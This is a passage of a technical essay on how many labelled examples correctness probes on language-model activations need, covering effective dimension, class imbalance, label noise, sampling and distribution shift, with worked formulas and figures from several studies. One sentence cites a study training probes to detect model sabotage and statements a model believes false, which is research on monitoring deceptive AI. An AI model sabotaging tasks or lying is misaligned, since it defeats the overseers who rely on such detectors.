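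### 160 examples in practice

If these numbers held for real activations, most published heads would be badly undertrained. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues provide a good test because they used exactly this kind of head. They trained it on increasing numbers of trivia questions, 10 times at each size, and averaged the AUROCs. They report robust performance from as few as 160 examples, and training on 2,560 matched the result from all 48,540.

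For Llama 3.1 8B, the head trained on all 48,540 examples had an AUROC of 0.804 on trivia. If D is chosen so that the formula matches this result, the formula predicts 0.67 with 2,560 examples and 0.55 with 160. The first prediction is wrong by more than 0.1, and an AUROC of 0.55 would hardly count as robust, since chance is 0.5.

The formula is also wrong about model size, since larger models needed fewer examples and it predicts they would need more. Llama 3.3 70B has activations of 8,192 numbers, twice as many as the 8B model, so the formula's noise term is twice as large for the same number of examples.

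### Effective dimension

In real activations, some directions vary far more than others and many dimensions are correlated, so the assumption that all dimensions vary equally and independently is unrealistic. Let S be the covariance matrix of the activations among answers with the same label. It contains the variance of each dimension and the covariance of each pair. For simplicity, suppose S is the same for correct and incorrect answers.

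The derivation then changes in two places. The averages are less accurate in directions of high variance, so the error e has covariance S(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). The scores along ŵ also have variance $\hat{w}^{\top} S \hat{w}$ instead of $\lVert \hat{w} \rVert^2$. The result is

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}{\sqrt{2\left(\delta^{\top} S\, \delta + \operatorname{trace}(S^2)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)\right)}}\right).$$

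The trace of S² is the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions, the uncorrelated directions that principal component analysis finds. The variances are squared because the variance along a direction affects both the error in the averages and how much that error changes the scores. In a low-variance direction, the averages are accurate, and any remaining error hardly affects the scores because new activations barely vary along that direction.

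To compare this with the first formula, let σ² be the variance along δ, and measure the distance between the means in units of σ, so that D = ‖δ‖/σ. The first formula then holds again, with d replaced by

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\operatorname{trace}(S^2)}{\sigma^4}.$$

This is the effective dimension. If every direction has variance 1, it equals d.

Suppose instead that 20 of the 4,096 directions have variance 1 and the other 4,076 have variance 0.01, and that δ lies among the first 20. The trace of S² is 20 + 4,076 × 0.0001 = 20.4, and σ² is 1, so the effective dimension is about 20. With a ceiling of 0.85, the formula gives 0.82 with 160 examples and 0.848 with 2,560. The low-variance directions account for two thirds of the total variance but only 2% of the noise term.

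Having activations that vary mainly in a few directions helps only if the difference δ between correct and incorrect answers also lies in those directions. If δ lay along one of the directions with variance 0.01, σ⁴ would be 0.0001 and the effective dimension would be about 204,000, or 50 times the real number of dimensions. Errors from the 20 high-variance directions would swamp the signal. A developer could avoid this by rescaling every principal direction to the same variance, which would bring the effective dimension back to 4,096.

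The fast learning that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found suggests that correctness shows up in high-variance directions. The learning curve also gives a rough estimate of the effective dimension. If "matches" means that a head trained on 2,560 examples comes within 0.005 of the full result, the effective dimension for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia is about 40 or less. With a dimension of 40, the formula gives 0.75 for 160 examples, which fits the description of robust performance much better than 0.55 does.

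David's results on mathematics problems point the same way, because his heads did well while reading only the highest-variance principal components.

These estimates are indirect, and a developer could instead measure the effective dimension from stored activations. The developer would pick groups of four activations with the same label, h₁ to h₄, and compute ((h₁ − h₂)ᵀ(h₃ − h₄))²/4 for each group. The average over many groups estimates the trace of S². For σ², the developer can use the variance of a well-trained head's scores on new answers with one label, provided the head's direction has length 1.

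### What fast learning does and doesn't show

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take the small number of examples needed as strong evidence that correctness is a linear feature of the activations. They argue that a difference-of-means head would need much more data if the signal were highly non-linear.

The formula doesn't support this. A difference-of-means head can learn only the part of the signal that shifts the mean, and any other signal doesn't affect how fast it learns that part. A non-linear signal would make the head's best achievable performance lower than a better head's, but the head wouldn't necessarily need more examples to reach it. Fast learning is evidence of a low effective dimension.

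They also suggest that larger models need fewer examples because correctness is more distinct in their activations. In the formula, this could mean a greater distance D or a smaller effective dimension. Distance alone can't explain it, because the second-largest model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, had an AUROC of only 0.735 on trivia, against 0.804 for Llama 3.1 8B. At equal effective dimension, the larger model would therefore need almost twice as many examples to make the noise equally small relative to the signal. If it needs fewer, its effective dimension must be lower.

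They also found that heads needed more training data for simple arithmetic questions, such as "What is 5 plus 2?", than for any other test set. They attribute this to arithmetic errors being so varied that it takes many examples to average them out. But every head on these curves was trained on trivia, and arithmetic was used only for testing, so varied arithmetic errors couldn't have made a head's averages less accurate.

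A more likely explanation comes from applying the derivation to a test set with a different covariance, S′. The noise term becomes trace(SS′)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). It is large if arithmetic activations vary a lot in the directions where trivia activations do, because those are the directions in which the averages are least accurate. The head also gets less signal in return if the two kinds of correctness only partly share a direction. (On GSM8K, the harder mathematics set, the curve stayed near chance at every size.)

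### Why the penalty matters

Most heads with published learning curves are logistic regressions, which the formula doesn't cover. Whether they benefit from a low effective dimension depends on the penalty.

When logistic regression is trained to completion without a penalty, the scale of its inputs does not affect its scores. If the developer multiplies a direction by 10, the optimiser finds a weight a tenth as large. Rescaling all directions to equal variance would therefore leave the scores unchanged. Such a head gains nothing from some directions varying more than others, and it needs many more examples than there are dimensions.

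An L2 penalty changes this by increasing the training loss when weights are large. A head needs a large weight to use a low-variance direction, so the penalised head relies mainly on high-variance directions. If those directions help predict correctness, the head can learn from few examples, as the difference-of-means head does.

### 100 labels for free-energy features

In *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, Khazem (2026) trained penalised logistic regressions on features of the attention maps. The method treats each layer's map as a network of tokens and summarises its structure in 90 numbers, using formulas from physics such as the one for free energy. A 32-layer model therefore yields 2,880 numbers per answer.

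The learning curve uses HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and hallucinated answers, with a fixed test set of 1,000 items. The paper doesn't name the frozen model. The head's AUROC was 0.84 with 100 training examples and 0.86 with all the training data. With 500 examples, it was 0.006 lower than with all the data.

These two points allow a rough check of the formula's shape. The gap to the full result was at most 0.025 with 100 examples and 0.006 with 500, so five times the data shrank it by a factor of about four. The formula predicts a factor slightly below five near the ceiling. The effective dimension estimated from each point is between 10 and 15. With 2,880 equal dimensions, 100 examples would have given an AUROC of about 0.56.

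Since this head is a logistic regression, the values of 10 to 15 summarise how fast it learned and don't measure the covariance of its inputs. They are still useful for comparing learning curves from heads with different ceilings and numbers of inputs.

### 250 labels on TruthfulQA

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared heads on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with one true and one false answer to each of 817 questions. The benchmark supplies these answers, so the labels show whether prepared text is true, not whether the model's own answers are correct. About 1,300 of the 1,634 answers were available for training. The researchers trained each head on 25, 50, 100, 250, 500 and all of these answers, and averaged the results over 10 random draws at each size.

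Two of the heads make a good comparison, because they differ so much in the number of inputs:

- **SAPLMA**, a version of Azaria and Mitchell's method, reads one token at one layer, which is 8,192 numbers.
- **DRIFT** averages the activations over the answer tokens at four layers and takes the differences between each pair of layers. With two extra numbers for each of the six pairs, this makes 49,164.

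SAPLMA and DRIFT were both near their peak with 250 examples. On the full data, SAPLMA scored 0.751 and DRIFT 0.729. If the number of inputs determined how many examples a head needs, DRIFT would have needed several times as many as SAPLMA.

Part of the reason is that DRIFT's inputs overlap. The three differences between neighbouring layers determine the other three, so half the inputs add nothing new. Removing this overlap still leaves about 24,600 dimensions, far too many for 250 examples under the equal-variance formula. If "near their peak" means within 0.02, DRIFT's effective dimension is about 10.

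A third head, LT-SVD, did not reliably beat chance with fewer than 500 examples. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that its features need more data to stabilise, but its signal may simply be very weak, since its AUROC was only 0.545 even with the full data. If that is close to its ceiling, its D² is about 1/35 of SAPLMA's, and it would need about 35 times as many examples as SAPLMA at the same effective dimension.

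In a separate comparison, the best single method stopped improving after 130 training examples on TruthfulQA and after 20 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. A plateau at 20 examples implies that the signal has an effective dimension of about four or less. A signal this simple may reflect the benchmark more than correctness in general.

### A fifth of the data for attention entropy

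*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* predicts correctness from how widely the model's attention is spread. For each of the model's attention heads (the components that compute the attention maps, unrelated to correctness heads), it averages a score over the answer tokens. The score is close to 0 when the attention head concentrates on a single token and close to 1 when it spreads over many. These averages, 1,024 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1,152 for Qwen3-8B, are the inputs to a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero.

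The learning curves for both models levelled off at about 20% of the training data on trivia, multi-step and medical questions. The main text gives 30,000 training examples per dataset and the appendix on data size gives 50,000, so 20% is either 6,000 or 10,000 examples. The AUROC shifts of up to 0.05 mentioned in the paper appear to come from its test of a higher sampling temperature, so the loss from using less data may be smaller.

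This curve is weaker evidence of a low effective dimension than the previous two. With 1,024 inputs and thousands of examples, even the equal-variance formula predicts a loss of only 0.01 to 0.02, so the head could depend on hundreds of inputs and the curve would still appear to level off at this point.

The same study also tests a score that needs no labelled examples. Its theory predicts that widely spread attention goes with wrong answers, so the score is the average of all the inputs with the sign reversed. Over five datasets, this score had an average AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B. On trivia alone, training raised the AUROC for Llama to 0.88. Knowing the direction in advance replaced a good deal of training data for Qwen, while nearly everything had to come from the labels for Llama.

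### A plateau that isn't the ceiling

All these learning curves level off early, so the heads probably had enough examples at the largest sizes tested. But a curve can flatten and then rise again more slowly if part of the signal lies in a few high-variance directions and part is spread thinly over many others.

In the earlier example with 20 high-variance and 4,076 low-variance directions, if the first group alone has a ceiling of 0.85 and the means within the second group are one standard deviation apart after rescaling to equal variance, the two groups together have a ceiling of 0.895. The formula gives these values when a linear head weights the two groups as well as possible at each training size.

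| Examples | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.83 |
| 500 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.87 |
| 100,000 | 0.89 |

Going from 500 to 1,000 examples adds only 0.006, a gain that variation between random subsets can easily hide. A developer who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the head had reached its ceiling, which is almost 0.05 higher. The rule about the last doubling fails here because it depends on the head learning every part of the signal at the same rate.

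TruthfulQA's training portion has only about 1,300 answers, too few to rule out a second rise. The trivia curves of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues extend to 48,540 examples, but they come from a difference-of-means head, which can't change how it weights the two groups as the data grow. Its plateau is good evidence of its own ceiling but only weak evidence of where a logistic regression would level off. A developer would need tens of thousands of labelled answers to look for a second rise.

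### Larger heads

A head that responds to combinations of inputs has more to estimate. There are 210 products of two among 20 directions (counting squares), and 8.4 million among 4,096. A low effective dimension therefore helps a larger head too, but that head still needs more examples than a linear one.

We can model a larger head as a difference-of-means head that reads the 20 directions and their 210 products, all with equal variance. We assume it has a ceiling of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for a linear head that reads only the 20 directions. With 160 examples, the formula gives 0.75 for the larger head and 0.82 for the linear one. They perform equally at about 1,000 examples, and with 10,000 the larger head is close to its ceiling. A real network needn't give every product equal variance, so it could need fewer examples than this, though poor optimisation could make it need more.

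The attention-entropy study compared logistic regression with a network with two hidden layers on the same inputs. The network did better in 10 of 17 combinations of model and dataset, by at most 0.026. In most cases, the larger head had enough data to match the linear one, but the inputs held little extra signal for it to use. The exception was Gemma 4 12B on multi-step questions, where the network scored 0.650 and logistic regression 0.828. Optimisation probably failed there, rather than the network having too few examples, because it coped with as many examples and more inputs on other models. The comparison covers only one training size, so it can't show whether more data would have given the network a clear advantage.

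In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of head, from linear ones to a small transformer, on between 3,000 and 152,980 transcripts. They found that detection of sabotage was still improving at the largest training set size. However, their labels mark statements that a model believes to be false, not incorrect answers.

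## How the balance of right and wrong answers limits a head

A set of 10,000 labelled answers may contain only a few hundred errors, and a head can learn about errors only from those few hundred. For the difference-of-means head, the noise term is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so the smaller group contributes more of the noise.

### Why strong models leave few errors

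The share of errors depends on both the model and the questions. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights got 64% of its intermediate answers right on GSM8K, and one with 70 billion got 84% right. On the much harder problems from the AIME mathematics contest, the same two models got 26% and 51% right. A developer who upgrades the model but keeps the old questions therefore gets fewer errors from the same amount of labelling.

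A weak model causes the opposite problem. Piotrowski and colleagues trained their head, LiLaVe, for three models on five mathematics benchmarks. Its AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.96 in every case except Gemma 2 2B on MATH, where it was 0.53. Gemma solved only about 5% of those problems, and they think this left the head too few correct answers to learn from.

This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. The head's training set of about 5,000 answers should still have contained about 250 correct ones, which would be plenty for some of the heads in the previous section. If the test used one answer to each of the 500 test problems, only about 25 were correct, and the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.06. That is far too small to explain a drop from 0.8 or more.

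AUROC is insensitive to the ratio of errors to correct answers in the test set, but replacing errors with correct answers in the training set still changes the head. *Peeking Inside LLMs* (Santra, Datta and Ghosh, 2026) uses AUROC to evaluate correctness heads for legal decisions, partly for its "robustness to class imbalance". That is a good reason to report AUROC, but it doesn't ensure that a head had enough errors to learn from. The heads in this paper probably did, since the models were right on only 54% to 61% of the test cases.

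### Equivalent balanced size

Suppose a training set has N answers, of which a share p are errors. It then has Np errors and N(1 − p) correct answers, so

$$\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2} = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} + \frac{1}{Np} = \frac{1}{Np(1-p)}.$$

An evenly split set of M answers has M/2 of each kind, which gives 2/M + 2/M = 4/M. The two sets estimate the difference between the class means equally well when these quantities are equal, that is, when

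$$M = 4Np(1-p).$$

The table lists this M, the equivalent balanced size, for 10,000 answers, along with the AUROC that the formula predicts for a head with a ceiling of 0.85. The first AUROC column assumes 4,096 equal dimensions, and the second assumes an effective dimension of 40, which is closer to what the trivia heads of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest. The last column shows how many randomly sampled answers a developer would have to label to match 10,000 balanced ones.

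| Errors among 10,000 answers | Equivalent balanced size | AUROC, 4,096 dimensions | AUROC, 40 dimensions | Answers needed to match 10,000 balanced ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 10,000 |
| 2,000 (20%) | 6,400 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 15,600 |
| 500 (5%) | 1,900 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 52,600 |
| 100 (1%) | 396 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 252,500 |

A moderate imbalance does little harm. A set with 20% errors is equivalent to a balanced set almost two thirds its size. Below about 5% errors, the equivalent balanced size is close to four times the number of errors, and the number of correct answers hardly matters. With 500 errors and 9,500 correct answers, the AUROC in the first column is 0.678, and unlimited correct answers would raise it only to 0.682.

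The second AUROC column shows that imbalance alone doesn't make a head undertrained. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust performance from 160 training examples. If those examples were split roughly evenly between right and wrong answers, about 40 errors and a large number of correct answers should work about as well. A head whose signal is weaker, or spread over more directions, could need thousands of errors.

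The formula for M assumes that correct and incorrect answers vary equally around their means. If incorrect answers vary more, their mean is harder to estimate, so an even split of a fixed number of labels is no longer best. For example, if the standard deviation of the incorrect answers is twice that of the correct answers in every direction, the best training set has two incorrect answers for every correct one.

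### Wrong labels do more damage when errors are rare

Suppose a grader mislabels 2% of answers at random. In a balanced set of 10,000 answers, this lowers the equivalent balanced size to about 9,200. If only 500 of the 10,000 answers are wrong, the grader marks 680 as wrong, but 190 of those are correct. The equivalent balanced size falls from 1,900 to about 1,300. With only 100 wrong answers, two thirds of the answers marked wrong are correct, and the size falls from 396 to about 130.

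This takes little work to repair. Rechecking the 680 answers marked incorrect, but not the other 9,320, would bring the size back to about 1,860.

### Class weights

The most common response to imbalance is to give each wrong answer more weight in the loss. This doesn't change a difference-of-means head, because it averages each class separately, and giving every wrong answer the same weight leaves their average unchanged.

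In logistic regression, class weights mainly shift the intercept. If each wrong answer counts c times in training, the predicted odds that an answer is correct fall by a factor of c, so the log-odds fall by log c. When 5% of answers are wrong, giving the two classes equal total weight means c = 19, and log 19 is 2.94. An answer that the unweighted head scored at 0.95 now gets 0.50, and one at 0.99 gets 0.84. This shift doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same. The weighted scores no longer estimate the probability that an answer is correct unless you add 2.94 back to their log-odds.

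The same reasoning applies to a head flexible enough to learn the true probabilities. Weights can change the ranking only when the head is too rigid to fit the data, has too few examples, or hasn't finished training.

A linear head can be too rigid when correct and incorrect answers have different covariance matrices, S₁ and S₀. If both classes follow bell curves, logistic regression with unlimited data and no penalty learns the direction

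$$w \propto (a_1 S_1 + a_0 S_0)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where a₁ and a₀ are each class's total weight in the loss times its average value of p(1 − p), with p here the head's predicted probability. If S₁ and S₀ are equal, the weights cancel out of the direction. If they differ, an unweighted head fits mostly the covariance of the common class.

In a simple example, each activation consists of two numbers, and the mean of each number differs by one unit between correct answers and errors. Both numbers have variance 1, except that the second has variance 9 among errors. With 5% errors, unweighted logistic regression gets an AUROC of about 0.76. Weighting the two classes equally raises it to 0.78, the highest a linear head can reach on this data. The gain is small given how different the two classes are.

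Class weights can also raise AUROC by making up for poor optimisation. The first step of gradient descent is proportional to the share of correct answers times the share of errors, which is 0.0475 at 5% errors and 0.25 at 50%. At 5% errors, giving the two classes equal total weight therefore makes the first step about five times as long, without changing its direction. A higher learning rate would do the same, so a developer should retune the unweighted head before attributing a gain to the weights.

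In the weighted loss of Zhang and colleagues, α = 1 gives correct and incorrect answers equal total weight, and larger values give correct answers more. They selected an α of 2 or 3 by search for all six models on GSM8K and MATH, and 3 was the highest value they tried. Their 8-billion-parameter model had 2.4 correct answers for every incorrect one on GSM8K, so the selected value of 3 favored correct answers even more than an unweighted loss would have.

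This is probably because they ranked the settings by validation accuracy, which rewards a head for favouring the common label. Their results therefore don't show whether weighting improved the ranking of answers.

One of their heads also shows how imbalance can make a head look useless at a fixed threshold. For QwQ-32B on GSM8K, the head accepted 99% of the correct answers, but only 83% of the answers it accepted were correct, and it rejected hardly any wrong answers. As with Azaria and Mitchell's network, a different threshold might fix this without retraining.

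### Discarding and duplicating answers

Undersampling means discarding correct answers until the classes are equal. For a difference-of-means head, this only loses information. In a dataset with 9,500 correct answers and 500 errors, cutting the correct answers to 500 lowers the equivalent balanced size from 1,900 to 1,000. AUROC then falls from 0.68 to 0.64 with 4,096 equal dimensions, but by only 0.004 with an effective dimension of 40.

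Undersampling can still be sensible when storage is limited, since saving every layer and token can take 25 megabytes per answer, but the developer doesn't have to make the classes equal. A dataset with n errors and k correct answers per error is equivalent to a balanced dataset of 4nk/(k + 1) answers. Keeping four correct answers per error gives 80% of the equivalent size that an unlimited supply would give, while keeping one gives 50%.

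Oversampling duplicates the errors instead. Including each error 19 times has the same effect on the loss as giving it a weight of 19, so oversampling has the same limits, and training takes longer. Developers need to split the data before duplicating errors, because otherwise copies of the same error end up in both the training and validation sets, and memorisation raises the validation score. Methods that create artificial errors by interpolating between real ones have the same limit, because the new points add no information about errors.

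### Other inputs and other classifiers

When a developer can't collect more wrong answers, a better representation might help the head learn more from the ones it has. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested one such representation on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation into a much longer vector in which most numbers are zero, and researchers hope that each nonzero number stands for one recognisable concept. If a few concepts were enough to decide the label, a head that read only those should need fewer examples.

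They selected the 16 or 128 numbers whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. For comparison, they trained five ordinary classifiers on the original activations of Gemma 2 9B: logistic regression, logistic regression after reducing the dimension, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small network. In one experiment, they varied the size of the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples. In another, they varied the share of positive labels from 5% to 95%, using the same share in the test set.

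The study then simulated a developer who picks whichever method has the best validation AUROC. Adding the sparse-autoencoder heads to the candidates did not improve average test performance at any size or class balance. The study compares methods at each balance, so it doesn't measure how much the imbalance itself lowers performance. Its labels also mostly mark properties of a text, such as its topic, rather than whether a model answered correctly. Still, it covers far more datasets than most studies of correctness heads, and there is little reason to expect correctness labels to be easier to predict.

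Rare labels also make it harder to select a head reliably. Developers picked the sparse-autoencoder heads more often at extreme imbalances, even though these heads did no better on average there. If 5% of 1,024 examples are positive and a fifth of the examples are held out for validation, the validation set contains about ten positives. Hanley and McNeil's formula then gives a standard error of about 0.085 for an AUROC of 0.80. Choosing among many methods and settings on such a set is largely a matter of luck, so it may be better to fix a simple head in advance or use cross-validation.

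### Harder questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing datasets on which their models had middling accuracy, so they had enough right and wrong answers to estimate both means. When accuracy is between 30% and 70%, the equivalent balanced size is at least 84% of the full number of answers.

This works well when the researcher is free to choose the questions. A developer whose users ask easy questions faces a trade-off, because the errors on harder questions may be different. Suppose the developer can train on either 10,000 easy questions with 5% errors or 10,000 hard ones with 50%, and the signal is equally strong in both. With 4,096 equal dimensions, the hard questions make better training data, even for a head that will be used on easy ones, as long as the true directions for the two sets are less than about 54° apart. With an effective dimension of 40, the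 limit is about 10°, because the easy questions already supply nearly enough errors.

Training a head on harder problems from another dataset can lower its score on easier ones. Piotrowski and colleagues found that on GSM8K, a head trained on GSM8K scored 0.86, but one trained on the harder problems of MATH scored 0.72. The gap was much smaller on MATH, where the GSM8K head scored 0.84 and the MATH head scored 0.88. Zhang and colleagues found no such penalty for an 8-billion-weight reasoning model, where the MATH head scored 0.83 on GSM8K and the GSM8K head scored 0.82. Because the penalty appears in some cases, it is safer to look for harder questions within the same source, or at least to test the head on the easy ones.

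### Several answers to one question

A developer can also sample several answers to each question at a temperature above zero, which makes the model choose less likely tokens more often. How much this helps depends on whether the answers to a question all get the same label.

Suppose 80% of the variance of an activation comes from the question and 20% from the particular answer. Five answers to the same question with the same label then have very similar activations. A difference-of-means head gets only about as much information from 500 such answers, five for each of 100 questions, as from 119 answers to separate questions.

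A question with both a right and a wrong answer is much more useful. The part of the activation that comes from the question is the same in both answers, so it cancels when the head subtracts one average from the other. In this example, one right and one wrong answer to each of 100 questions give as precise an estimate of the difference as 1,000 answers to separate questions, half of them right.

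The cancellation also removes information about difficulty, so a head trained only on such pairs can help choose among several answers but doesn't learn which questions are hard. A head that reads only the question learns nothing from these pairs, because its input activation is the same for both answers. Repeated answers can help such a head only by improving the estimate of how often the model gets each question right.

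Piotrowski and colleagues varied the sampling temperature of the training answers for Llama 3.1 8B. On GSM8K, AUROC rose with the training temperature. On MATH it rose up to a temperature of 0.6 and then levelled off, and on simple linear equations it hardly changed. They suggest that higher temperatures make the examples more varied and more often produce both right and wrong answers to the same question.

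A higher temperature probably also produces more errors overall, which would improve the balance, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Only comparisons among the higher temperatures are fair, because the training sets at temperature 0 had one answer per question and the others had eight. The final version of LiLaVe used five temperatures from 0 to 1, which gave about 5,000 answers to 1,000 questions per benchmark. Its decision trees were trained without class weights.

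Errors sampled at a high temperature may also differ from those sampled at a low one. Piotrowski and colleagues found that GSM8K answers were easier to classify at higher temperatures, probably because the errors were easier to detect. If a system will run at temperature 0, its head also needs to be trained on errors from temperature 0.

### Keeping each question in one split

All the answers to a question must go into the same split (training, validation or test). Otherwise the head can score too high on held-out answers by repeating the label it learned for the same question in training. The risk is greatest for questions whose answers all have the same label, which are also the questions that add least to training.

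Zhang and colleagues kept their test questions separate but divided the remaining intermediate answers at random into training and validation sets. For one model on GSM8K, 1,000 questions yielded 7,379 answers, so nearly every validation answer had others from the same question in the training set. This overlap doesn't inflate their test results, but they used the validation set to decide when to stop training and to choose settings, so they may have trained some heads for too long or with too weak a penalty. Splitting by question would have avoided the overlap without extra labels.

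### Finding more errors

Labelling answers at random takes an average of 20 labels to find each error when 5% of answers are wrong, and 100 when 1% are. A developer can reduce this number by scoring unlabelled answers with an existing head and labelling only those with low scores. A head with an AUROC of 0.76 can flag 80% of the errors along with 44% of the correct answers. When 5% of answers are wrong, the developer then needs about 11 labels per error instead of 20. With an AUROC of 0.92, the developer needs about 4.

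The drawback is that this method finds the errors the head can already detect. Errors the model makes confidently get high scores, so nobody labels them and they stay out of the next training set too. Selecting questions on which sampled answers disagree has the same weakness, because it misses questions the model gets wrong the same way every time. Labelling a random sample of high-scoring answers would add some of these errors to the data.

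Another option is to use wrong answers from a different model. Piotrowski and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B read answers written by Phi-3.5-mini, then applied the head they had trained on Llama's own answers. Its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.94 on the five benchmarks, never more than 0.02 below that of a head trained on Phi's own activations. They used Phi's answers only for testing, but the result suggests that a strong model's activations contain a usable signal when it reads a weaker model's mistakes. This approach can't help a head that reads only the question, because that head's labels depend on what the strong model gets wrong.

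### When a whole kind of error disappears

A training set can contain enough errors overall but almost none of one kind. Suppose errors come in two kinds, A and B, that differ from correct answers in perpendicular directions, and a head trained on either kind alone can reach an AUROC of at most 0.85. If 90% of the training errors are of kind A, a difference-of-means head with unlimited data reaches 0.85 on A but only 0.55 on B. On a test set with the same mix, its overall AUROC is still 0.82.

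More random answers won't change this, because the mix stays the same. Training on equal numbers of A and B raises the AUROC against B to 0.77 but lowers the AUROC against A to the same value. On the old test set, the overall AUROC falls from 0.82 to 0.77. A developer who expects kind B to become more common should change the test set along with the training set, or the improvement will appear as a drop in AUROC.

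Cieślak and Łubiński tested the effect of adding missing errors on GoEmotions, a set of online comments labelled by emotion. Their classifier had to detect annoyance from a comment's words, so annoyed comments stood in for errors.

| Training data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only eight annoyed comments left | 0.545 |
| The same, plus 80 random comments | 0.550 |
| The same, plus 80 annoyed comments | 0.606 |
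| All annoyed comments kept | 0.679 |

The same amount of labelled data helped about twelve times as much when it was of the missing kind. Assuming a ceiling of 0.679 and an effective dimension that matches the first row, the finite-sample formula predicts 0.62 for 88 annoyed comments, close to the observed 0.606. Cieślak and Łubiński designed this test after seeing other results, and their small classifier took text as input instead of activations, so the exact figures may not carry over to correctness heads.

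A kind of error can disappear because the model improves, as with the unboxed answers on GSM8K. In another experiment, Cieślak and Łubiński had language models propose ways to process heart recordings, and a head checked whether each proposal stayed within time and memory limits. At first, 87% of the usable batches from a Llama model contained at least one proposal over the limits. After further training, none did.

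They then retrained the head on the new proposals, with correct labels for the limits, and tested it on the original ones. The AUROC of a head made of boosted decision trees fell from 1.000 to 0.765, while a small network stayed at 0.999, so some heads are evidently much more vulnerable than others. Keeping old errors in the training data, by mixing in an equal number of the original proposals, held both heads at 1.000.

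To keep the old errors for a head that reads activations, the developer has to run the old questions and answers through the new version of the model and save its activations, because the stored ones came from the old version. The correctness labels remain valid because the text hasn't changed.

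## When more data of the same kind does not help

More examples bring a head closer to the best performance it can reach on one source of questions, with one way of labelling the answers. A head can reach that limit and still do badly on the questions users ask. This looks like undertraining, but labelling more answers from the same source will help very little.

### Trivia heads on GSM8K

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained heads on trivia questions and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. AUROC stayed near chance at every training size, up to the full 48,540 questions. They take this to mean that factual and arithmetic correctness lie along different directions in the activations. In their view, the factual direction is "structurally misaligned with reasoning tasks", not just poorly estimated.

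Simple geometry explains why such a curve would be flat. Suppose the activations vary equally in all directions, and solved and unsolved GSM8K problems are D standard deviations apart along their own best direction. A head whose direction is at an angle θ to that one sees a separation of only D cos θ, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D \cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

More trivia examples bring the head closer to the true trivia direction, but they don't change the angle between that direction and the GSM8K direction. If that angle is 90°, the head's AUROC on GSM8K is 0.5 however large the training set is.

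A head trained on GSM8K itself gives an estimate of D. The paper reports accuracies between 0.65 and 0.67 for these heads. This is probably balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on right and wrong answers, because Mistral 7B solved only 10.7% of the problems, so calling all its answers wrong would be 89% accurate. Assuming two bell curves of equal width, the reported accuracies correspond to AUROCs of about 0.71 to 0.73, and the angles for the six models are between 63° and 90°. These figures are rough because real activations don't vary equally in all directions, but they show that the activations contain a usable signal about GSM8K before the model starts its answer, and that the trivia heads mostly miss it.

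The directions do seem to differ, but it is less clear that the difference is between facts and arithmetic. The same trivia heads scored between 0.78 and 0.86 on questions such as "What is 604 minus 866?", and for five of the six models they scored higher on these questions than on trivia. Ranking long multiplications below additions may have been enough to get those scores. Factual questions don't all share one direction either. The directions learned on the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular, with cities and notable people as the main exception, and the trivia heads scored only 0.59 to 0.77 on questions about Olympic medals.

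The prompt also limits what the GSM8K result can show about reasoning. Its three examples each give a boxed number with no working, which pushes the models to answer immediately, and the models solved between 10.7% and 44.3% of the problems. The labels therefore mostly reflect which problems a model can solve without written working. Many of the labels would be different if the prompt had let the models work through each problem.

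The choice of layer also explains part of the failure. The researchers chose one layer per model by its AUROC on trivia, which for Llama 3.3 70B was layer 76 of 80. A trivia head at layer 32 of the same model scored 0.625 on GSM8K, compared with 0.499 at layer 76, and 0.979 on simple arithmetic, compared with 0.835. For four of the six models, using the best layer for GSM8K raised the score there by at least 0.06. Picking layers by their test scores exaggerates such gains, but probably only slightly with about 8,000 problems. For Ministral 8B the best layer was layer 2, which is so close to the input that the head may have used little more than the length or wording of the problem.

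A head's ranking of answers can also carry over to a new kind of question when its threshold does not. On questions about cities, the trivia head for Ministral 8B had an AUROC of 0.840, but with the threshold chosen on trivia its accuracy was 0.500, no better than chance. A head trained on the city questions had an accuracy of 0.774. If the scores for correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.84 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.76, so a new threshold would recover nearly all of the loss. Choosing that threshold would take a small set of labelled city questions and no retraining.

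### One head for mathematics and trivia

Ghasemabadi and Niu trained Gnosis, the head that reads a whole answer, on mathematics and trivia together, and it did well on both. This result partly tests the two-directions account, since it shows that one head can handle both subjects if its training data include both.

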